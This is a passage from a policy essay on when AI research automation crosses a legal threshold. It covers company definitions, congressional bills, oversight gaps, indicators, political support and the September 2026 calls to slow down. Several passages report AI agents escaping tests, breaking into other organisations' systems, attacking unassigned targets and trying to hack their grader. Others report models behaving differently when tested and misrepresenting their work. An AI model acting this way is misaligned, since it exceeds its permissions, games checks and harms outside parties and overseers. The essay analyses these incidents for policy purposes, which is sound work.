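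But the line has to come early enough for legislators to act before full automation. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research kept rising at its recent average of five percentage points a month, it would go from 50% to 100% in ten months. A legislature that started work at the 50% mark and needed 18 months to pass a law would finish eight months after full automation. The line would work much better as a trigger in a law that the legislature had already passed, with duties that took effect when AI crossed it.

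## How companies and lawmakers define the threshold, and whether anyone would see it crossed

A law that takes effect when AI crosses a line needs a definition that officials can apply. Researchers, companies and members of Congress have proposed several, and they give different answers about the same company. Three imaginary companies show where they differ:

- *The coding company.* AI writes nearly all the code, but people choose the research.
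- *The tuning company.* AI adjusts one small part of its own training, such as how much each batch of examples changes the weights. People do everything else.
- *The secretly automated company.* AI does all the research, and the company tells no one.

Only the secretly automated company has certainly crossed the threshold, since its AI can do essentially all AI research without people. A good definition should include that company and exclude the tuning company. The coding company is a harder case because its progress may already be unusually fast.

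### Two thresholds from an expert workshop

In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. This wording doesn't specify what counts as approval. An engineer who clicks "accept" on a thousand changes a day approves each one explicitly but understands few of them. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to be more exact in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which proposes two thresholds from a two-day workshop of 20 experts.

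By their definition, AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" if a company would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The coding company has probably reached this point, and Anthropic may have too. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done with AI, though this estimate is disputed. If it is right, giving up AI would cut their output by more than half, while losing half the staff would cut it by about half at most.

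This threshold comes well before full automation, which suits its purpose as a deadline for safety preparations. By the time companies reach it, they should understand every safety-critical detail of how they train and test their models. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

AI agents cross the other threshold if they could, within about a year, reach capabilities that would disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computing power a frontier developer uses for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By the time agents cross this threshold, companies should be telling their governments promptly about new catastrophic risks and protecting their software against the best-equipped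 thieves.

Nobody could check in advance whether AI meets this definition, because it depends on what AI would achieve over the coming year. Clymer and colleagues propose no way to measure this and accept that AI may never cross the threshold. Even the secretly automated company might not cross it if a shortage of chips kept its progress slow.

They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Anyone who agrees with Clark that a model will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028 would have to start preparing by the end of 2026.

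### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has the most exact definition. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they meet either of two tests:

- *Replacement.* The models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost.
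- *Doubled progress.* Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

The replacement test is the closest to the threshold as the term is used here. It depends on what the models can do, so Anthropic could meet it while keeping all its staff. But it is hard to check without handing the research over to AI, because good results on week-long tasks don't show that it could run a research programme for a year.

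Doubled progress is easier to measure. Anthropic defines it as making two years' worth of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubled progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, because the ninefold gain would happen twice.

The coding company would fail the replacement test but could pass the other. Anthropic is much like the coding company, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is almost exactly at the threshold. The true figure could be higher by Anthropic's definition, because Claude was already helping with research during part of METR's comparison period. But a year of data can't show that the acceleration will continue.

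Crossing the threshold calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, to pursue unconventional security projects, and to have an outside expert review its risk reports. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security that could withstand even hackers working for powerful states, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

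OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. AI reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would count as evidence either an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

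The speed test would give a very late warning. If OpenAI took four months to confirm a fivefold pace, it would make 20 months' worth of progress in that time. A company that quadrupled its pace would never meet the test. The superhuman scientist test could give an earlier warning, but the online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for recognising such a scientist. The essay also points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

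In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the only time the company has declared a model Critical in any field. A week later, Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, used the strict definition of recursive self-improvement and said that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today". An earlier OpenAI policy document, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, used the inclusive definition and mentioned "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems".

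A definition that requires the absence of people is also easy to evade. One of OpenAI's goals in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) is to find ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop". This is sensible, but a less careful company could keep one person to approve whatever the AI proposes and say that its research was not fully autonomous.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, as quoted by Clymer and colleagues, describes the risk as "the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". Taken alone, this description is too broad, since even the tuning company's AI might speed up progress slightly. It is also too narrow, because a company that automates its own research on purpose isn't misusing its model in any ordinary sense.

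Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the first of these broke promises people had relied on, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Frequent revision makes sense while the technology is changing quickly, but if a law relied on a company's own threshold, the company could change when the law applies.

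### What the bills would prohibit

A bill in Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and any systems with certain "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

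Read literally, "modify its own functions" is too broad and too narrow. It would cover the tuning company, and perhaps any agent that writes itself a new tool. But it might not cover the secretly automated company if each of its models built a separate successor and left itself unchanged. The phrase fits Yudkowsky's seed AI better than current practice. The capacity to deceive humans is also broad, because Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes misrepresent their work.

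Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act targets the feedback loop more directly. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill based on CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna shared. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that, without human involvement, alter their basic goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. Companies could develop such models only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had given permission.

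The part about shutdown controls is fairly easy to apply, because an investigator could look for a specific change in the records. "Recursively self-improve" is much less clear. Every frontier company already does it under Ord's inclusive definition, but none does under Anthropic's strict one. The ambiguity matters especially because the bill includes criminal penalties for people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, and they would need to know what the law forbids.

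The table applies each definition to the three companies, assuming that somebody knows all the facts.

| Definition | Coding company | Tuning company | Secretly automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues: most research automated | Probably yes | No | Yes |
| Clymer and colleagues: rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities | Unlikely | No | Only if progress is fast enough |
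| Anthropic | Only if progress doubles | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Only if progress is five times as fast | No | Only if the AI is superhuman or progress is five times as fast |
| Sanders–Casar: "modify its own functions" | Unclear | Probably yes | Not if each model builds a separate successor |
| Khanna: "recursively self-improve" | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Yes |

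Anthropic's definition gives the most sensible results because it combines a test of what AI can do with a test of how fast it is progressing. It would have a serious weakness as a legal rule, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met either test.

### Why outsiders might miss it

Companies use their newest AI internally before they release it, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could therefore happen without outsiders knowing. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that once a model is public, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. A model that only staff can use gets none of this scrutiny, although it may have fewer safeguards and be able to edit the company's code or launch training runs.

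Outsiders may disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold, even after a visible incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) disagreed about whether the company had already passed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Others thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of attack. Crossing the threshold for AI research would probably be harder to notice, since it needn't harm anyone outside the company.

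Kwon and Casper compared three sets of rules that already include provisions on internal use: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but one trigger is using a model "extensively", which the law doesn't define | Same as California | Probably, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" |
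| What do regulators receive regularly? | A confidential summary of the risks every quarter | Same as California | A general description of safety procedures, with detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| When must companies report serious incidents? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Throughout the model's life, even if they never release it |
| Who helps regulators find problems? | Whistleblowers, whom the law protects if they work on serious safety risks | A public office with which developers must register | Companies themselves, mainly |

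Because "extensively" is undefined, a company might run a thousand agents every night and call it testing. Kwon and Casper point out that using AI for research both does useful work and helps develop the next system, so it is hard to separate testing from use. The EU exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think developing commercial models shouldn't qualify.

Another gap is that companies mostly decide which changes are large enough to report. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little further each day and gives it new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, though no single change seemed important. The quarterly summaries in California and New York limit this problem, but less so as progress speeds up.

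The largest gap is verification. California and New York receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither state's law provides an independent way to check the summaries. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code and model weights, but they would have to know what to ask for. Its ban on deployment without compliance would also apply only when a system leaves the company. The few companies at the frontier are well known, but it is much harder to find out what they run internally.

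### Fourteen signs of automation

Regulators could ask for more specific information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, which fall roughly under four questions.

| Question | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Scores on tests of AI research; results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks |
| How much does the company rely on AI? | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; which actions AI may take without human approval |
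| How fast is AI improving? | The yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
| Can people still oversee it? | How often safeguards catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work, compared by how closely people checked it; real incidents in which AI subverted research |

Comparing AI alone with teams of AI and skilled people comes closest to measuring the threshold. If adding people no longer improves the results on a wide range of research tasks, AI may be able to do the research without them. Such experiments are expensive because companies have to recruit experts, and the results depend on which experts and tasks they choose. Ordinary tests are cheaper, but they mostly cover programming, and some of the answers may have been in the AI's training data.

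No single indicator would identify the secretly automated company. It might employ fewer researchers, but companies also lay people off to save money. It would probably use more computing power to run AI agents internally, but a company might also do that to produce training data. The evidence would be much stronger if both changes happened while AI gained permission to start large training runs without approval. At the coding company, by contrast, people would still make the important decisions, and teams of people and AI would still outperform AI alone.

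Other indicators would show whether oversight was failing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects. Tests for misaligned behaviour are less reliable because frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive. One proposal is for companies to report some of it confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals, starting with incidents, AI's role in major decisions, and how companies divide their computing power and spending. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company that was far ahead of the rest. Independent researchers could estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources as a rough check.

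A company that wanted to hide full automation could still report false numbers. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside certain AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. Khanna's bill would put auditors in every frontier company and have them report directly to the new agency. The auditors could compare the company's figures with its logs, talk to researchers and see who was really making decisions. Auditors are the most convincing answer to secret automation, though they couldn't inspect a project in a country that refused to admit them.

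### Acting early on weak evidence or late on strong evidence

Even with good information, a government has to decide how sure it must be before acting. Suppose a law applied once AI had doubled the pace of progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On that estimate, a regulator told to act unless it could rule out a doubling would act now, while one told to wait until the whole interval was above 2 would do nothing yet.

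OpenAI has used the earlier kind of trigger for cybersecurity. It announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level and warned the public, and further tests then confirmed that it had. But an early trigger will sometimes be wrong, and a government that halted research over a false alarm would find it harder to get support the next time.

If AI progress has doubled in speed and officials take another year to confirm it, AI will make two years' worth of progress at the old pace while they wait for stronger evidence.

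Choosing what to measure involves a similar trade-off. Kwon and Casper contrast rules based on what an AI system does with mechanical limits, such as a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally. A rule that applies when AI makes the main research decisions is close to what matters, but regulators would depend heavily on the company's word. Computing power is easier to verify, but a limit on it could cover a company that uses AI for routine office work and miss one whose research agents are very efficient.

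*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards at a series of agreed capability thresholds. One proposed measure is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies can calculate it precisely, but it doesn't show how much of their research AI is doing. OpenAI has not set the exact thresholds.

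A law could reduce the problem by attaching light duties to early signs and heavier ones to stronger evidence. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might sensibly trigger less demanding precautions. For example, companies might have to report on automation once AI did a quarter of their research, and admit auditors once it did half. Anthropic's own figures suggest it has already reached the first level. Restrictions on further training could wait until both progress had clearly doubled and AI working alone matched teams of humans and AI. A false alarm at the first stage would create some paperwork for a company, and the reports would give regulators better evidence for deciding about the restrictions.

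## How political support for restricting AI builds, and how fast

A law that starts with light duties and adds heavier ones later would still need a legislature willing to pass it. Far more politicians and voters worry about advanced AI in 2026 than a few years ago, but worry leads to laws only under certain conditions.

### When problem, proposal and politics meet

The best-known account of why governments suddenly act on an issue they have long ignored is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon drew on nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that a new measure needs three things, which develop largely independently of each other:

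- *A problem.* Officials start to see a situation as a problem when the statistics get worse, a crisis occurs or an existing programme fails.
- *A proposal.* Specialists draft and revise possible measures for years, often before anyone in power is interested.
- *Favourable politics.* The public mood shifts, interest groups gain or lose strength, and elections bring in new people.

A policy window usually opens because a problem has become pressing or the politics have changed. Someone then has to connect a finished proposal to that problem or political change before attention moves elsewhere. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who do this, and they have often waited years for the chance.

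Most Americans now see AI as a problem, but their concern may be job losses, electricity bills, hacking or the loss of human control. Proposals for reporting and testing are well developed, and other legislatures can copy the text of California's law. Proposals for verifying an international pause are much less developed. If concern about electricity prices made it possible to pass a law, the bill that was ready might be a ban on new data centres in one state, which would not restrict the automation of AI research.

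Proposals about AI go out of date much faster than proposals for a health insurance scheme, which can wait a decade because hospitals change slowly. A rule that compares AI progress with its pace in 2024, as OpenAI's framework does, may make little sense by the time there is a political opportunity to adopt it, so someone has to keep rewriting it.

### Persuading officials

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, describes two routes to political will. One is to persuade the people who make and enforce policy, and the other is to make inaction costly for them through public pressure. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does the persuading, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He divides officials into four levels:

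| Level | What the official believes or does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction |
| 2 | Actively pushes for safety measures |
| 3 | Champions them even alone or at some political cost |

Segerie roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums haven't even reached Level 0. He thinks the people who matter most number between 100 and 1,000 worldwide. They include advisers, senior officials and journalists, because presidents and ministers get most of their views from the people around them.

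A single conversation rarely changes someone's mind. Segerie cites research by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A minister's adviser may respond better to evidence than a voter does, but the adviser also hears from the other side. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

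Persuasion can work faster where nobody has tried it before. Segerie reports that one campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI brought together Canadian members of parliament from several parties, which led to hearings on superintelligence.

### Forty members of Congress

Segerie measures progress in the United States by counting the members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The count had reached 40 by July 2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and he writes that it doubles roughly every 5.5 months. At that rate, it would reach 268, a majority of the 535 members, after about 2.7 doublings, or 15 months, in October 2027.

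The figures behind this date are inconsistent. Doubling every 5.5 months since early 2023 would have multiplied the count more than a hundredfold, but it has grown only from a handful to 40. If it started at five, it has doubled about every 14 months on average, so the 5.5-month rate can describe only part of the period. Segerie himself wishes the trend were as solid as METR's trend in AI capabilities.

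Growth must also slow as the count approaches 535, the number of seats in Congress. If the count kept doubling, it would pass that limit in the spring of 2028. The members who speak up first are probably the most interested in the subject, and the rest will be harder to reach.

| Assumption about the count | When half of Congress would have spoken |
|---|---|
| It keeps doubling every 5.5 months | October 2027 |
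| It follows an S-shaped curve that starts at that rate and eventually includes everyone | Early 2028 |
| It grows at its average rate since early 2023, starting from five | Autumn 2029 |
| It levels off below half | Never |

Even the earliest date would be of little help in predicting when Congress might restrict AI. Segerie places these 40 members at Level 0 or 1 and counts about three champions in the whole Congress. He names Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders later became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the number of champions also doubled every 5.5 months, they would need three years to become a majority.

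Some members of Congress discuss AGI as a reason to develop AI faster. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists roughly 20 members who take the prospect seriously, including two Republican representatives, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, who worry only about losing an AI race to China. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, then played a clip from *The Matrix* and called the nightmare scenario "a wake-up call for Congress" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

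Party loyalty is another obstacle. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members by their overall attitude to AI and found a strikingly partisan split. Concern about AGI looks evenly spread, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in one version of Segerie's count, but a Republican who fears losing control of AI may still vote with a party that mostly favours building it.

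Counting the members of Congress who have spoken about AGI could also make a law look further away than it is. An ordinary bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Most members who vote for a bill never give a speech on its subject. If party leaders wanted a law on AI research, they could pass one long before half of Congress had mentioned AGI.

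### Public concern and public priorities

Public pressure works when politicians expect to lose votes by doing nothing. Polls directly about AI suggest very broad support for action. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether future AI might threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey centre AP-NORC asked that same month whether AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

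People answer differently when they are asked about AI alongside other issues. In an October poll described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), people could name several important issues. On election day, voters had to choose one, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to predict voters' top three issues.

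| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Is AI developing too quickly? | 64% yes | Labow |
| Which issues are among the most important for your vote? | AI 35%, the economy 85% | EconoTimes |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | The economy about 40%, the state of democracy about 30% | PBS News |
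| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (congressional staff) | AI or data centres 6%, inflation 93% | Punchbowl News |

On election day, the remaining 30% or so was split among AI, health care, immigration, war and everything else. A politician who ignores AI therefore risks few votes for now. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbies win most easily on issues that voters pay little attention to. If he is right, public concern about human survival, even at 73%, won't overcome organised opposition from AI companies until more people base their votes on it.

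Public concern about AI isn't growing steadily. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. By September, Quinnipiac's figure was 53%. Voters could still come to give AI a higher priority while their opinion of it stays the same. In June, 74% told pollsters that AI would become a more important political issue, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

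How much restriction people want depends on the options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters who had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. The institute advocates AI regulation, which is a reason for caution about its polls, but this result doesn't help the case for a ban. A politician could reasonably read the two polls as support for strict rules and a slower pace rather than a mandate to halt development permanently.

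Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policy. Both parties therefore have support to gain, and a measure restricting AI has a better chance of passing while AI isn't yet a partisan issue.

Political pressure to restrict AI is strongest over data centres. Quinnipiac found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also showed large majorities against them. Residents can object to a data centre at a local planning meeting, but they have no similar forum for recursive self-improvement. If enough communities refused data centres, AI companies would have fewer chips for research. But companies can build elsewhere, and residents who object to noise or electricity prices may be satisfied with a quieter building and cheaper power.

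### Waiting for an accident

Many people who want AI restricted expect an accident to create the political support they need. Aviation rules followed a series of crashes, and American nuclear regulation became much stricter after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979. A similar shock from AI could make the issue a top political priority within days.

Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives several reasons not to rely on a disaster to build support for restricting AI. As AI becomes more capable, the risk of disaster may grow without becoming more visible. Suppose safeguards stop amateurs from using AI to make a biological weapon, while a well-funded group gets closer to success each year. The public would see nothing until the group succeeded, so the first warning would be a catastrophe. Job losses could also go unnoticed, because a firm that hires slightly fewer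 graduates each year doesn't make the news.

Governments might also fail to recognise AI's part in a disaster. After a large cyberattack, people would first see computer failures and power cuts, and investigators might take months to discover that AI had written the attack software. By then, legislators would already have responded with stricter security rules for power companies, without restricting AI models. Leicht therefore wants more investment in tracing harm back to AI quickly, while people are still paying attention.

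A shock could also involve an AI risk other than recursive self-improvement. If a faked video of a finance minister crashed the markets, legislators would regulate faked videos. Leicht suspects that the first shock matters most, because parties and lobbies then take positions that they defend for years. They would already be committed to those positions if a more relevant accident happened later.

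Segerie's experience supports much of this. When Anthropic's Mythos model demonstrated powerful hacking abilities in 2026, he found ministers' advisers more willing to discuss cyberattacks, but they went no further and asked whether it was hype. He cites the activist Holly Elmore, who argues that an event changes people's minds only if they already believe such an event would prove AI dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens, and see an obvious next step. Many AI safety researchers had expected clear evidence of a model deceiving its trainers to be a reason to shut everything down. When Anthropic published an experiment of this kind, experts were arguing within days over whether it counted.

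But Leicht's claim that near-misses rarely make national headlines looks too strong after the summer of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was widely reported, though it was not a catastrophe. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals amid such incidents. Rep. Casar's office wrote to the Speaker of the House asking for hearings, citing three cases in which Anthropic's models had left their test environment to hack another organisation. The calls for a slowdown that September would test whether such attention could lead to more than hearings.

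A shock that mobilises governments can still produce poor policy. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht warns that people who fear AI may blame scapegoats and back loosely related demands, and that a party returning to power might impose harsh rules mainly to punish its opponents' allies in the technology industry. The next government would then have strong reason to repeal those rules.

The AI policy analyst Dean Ball fears that acting early could also lock in bad rules. Segerie thinks he and Ball disagree mainly about the risk of an AI takeover, which Segerie puts near 50% and Ball considers low. If the risk is near 50%, almost any delay is worse than a clumsy law, but if it is very small, a clumsy law could easily do more harm than it prevents. They might still agree on drafting good rules before the next accident, since this improves the result whenever governments decide to act.

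### How long laws and treaties have taken

Even after a measure has political support, it takes time to prepare. The table shows the time from the first concrete proposal by a legislator or government until the law or treaty entered into force. The last column shows when a new measure proposed in January 2027 would enter into force if it took equally long.

| Measure | First concrete proposal | Final approval or signature | In force | Preparation time | If work began in January 2027 |
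|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | February 2024, as SB 1047 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Just under 2 years | December 2028 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | 3 years and 3 months | April 2030 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5 to 6 years | 2032 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years and 5 months | June 2038 |

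If Clark is right that a model will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028, only the Californian timetable would be fast enough, and barely. If the threshold comes in 2032, METR's median, a law like the EU's would come about two years before it, and a treaty like the Montreal Protocol would come at about the same time.

How long each measure took depends partly on the starting date chosen. SB 53 took less than a year if counted from its own introduction in January 2025. The Montreal Protocol took more than 14 years if counted from 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. All four measures also succeeded, while many proposals never become law. Enforcement can take even longer. The European Commission could not fine the makers of general-purpose AI models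 under the AI Act until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

SB 53 passed quickly because it built on an earlier bill that had failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September but asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53, Wiener's next bill, drew on their report. It dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047 and mostly required large developers to disclose safety practices that several of them had already adopted voluntarily.

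The EU also saved time because its legislators were already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They added rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had lacked, and reached a political agreement in December 2023. Starting a new law would probably have taken much longer.

Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took only nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. Governments had already agreed on a framework convention in 1985, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole that year made the danger much more vivid. The negotiators could count the regulated chemicals by weight, and relatively few companies made them. The largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The treaty also started with partial cuts, leaving governments to agree on a full phase-out three years later.

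The Non-Proliferation Treaty was slow to negotiate because it affected the security of rival powers. Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over whether NATO could share nuclear weapons with West Germany, and other countries objected to inspections. Once the two superpowers submitted identical drafts in August 1967, the treaty was ready for signature within 11 months.

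Rival governments have sometimes reached agreements faster by leaving out what they couldn't verify. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They exempted underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The final talks took under two weeks, and the treaty was in force by October 1963, but experts had been working on detection since 1958.

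A treaty to pause frontier AI would resemble the Montreal Protocol in one helpful way, since only a few companies train the most capable models. In most other respects it would be more like the nuclear treaties, because the United States and China would each fear that the other was cheating, and training runs are harder to detect from a distance than atmospheric nuclear tests. The CFC maker DuPont could expect to sell replacements for CFCs, whereas an AI company that stopped training frontier models could only keep selling its existing ones.

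## What the slowdown calls of September 2026 led to

On September 12, 2026, the head of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and within a day the heads of its main American rivals had agreed. Several companies were now asking for restrictions on their own products, which companies usually resist. By early December, no government had required a slowdown. The companies had adopted or promised new safety practices, but few of these slow AI progress directly.

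Even California's SB 53 did not take effect until just under a year after it was introduced, so the lack of a law after twelve weeks proves little. The steps governments and companies took in those weeks, and the reasons they gave for not doing more, are more informative.

### From the June report to the September essay

The US government had already shown its approach on June 2, when President Trump signed an order on voluntary government reviews of powerful models before their release. He had called off signing an earlier version in May because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reports. A draft had allowed 90 days for each review, but the final order allowed 30 after the industry objected, according to PPC Land.

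Two days later Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said this would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic promised research and discussions on these problems, but did not slow down.

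In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Other companies then disclosed milder incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and mentions one incident at Meta.

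Public alarm peaked only in the second week of September, after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill all humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed him. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security researcher Connor Martin also points to a new Anthropic report on attempts to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons. He thinks the warnings had a cumulative effect because more people were using AI and could see how powerful it was.

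### Amodei's case for "pacing"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. In June his company had used the term in its strict sense and said "we are not there yet". The definition had changed more than the facts since then, but the looser wording made the problem sound immediate.

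Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident. The agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, which he attributed to their limited abilities. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

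That would put the danger between March and September 2027. Even a law that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect only near the end of that period, so on Amodei's own forecast the companies might well have to act first. He proposed three steps:

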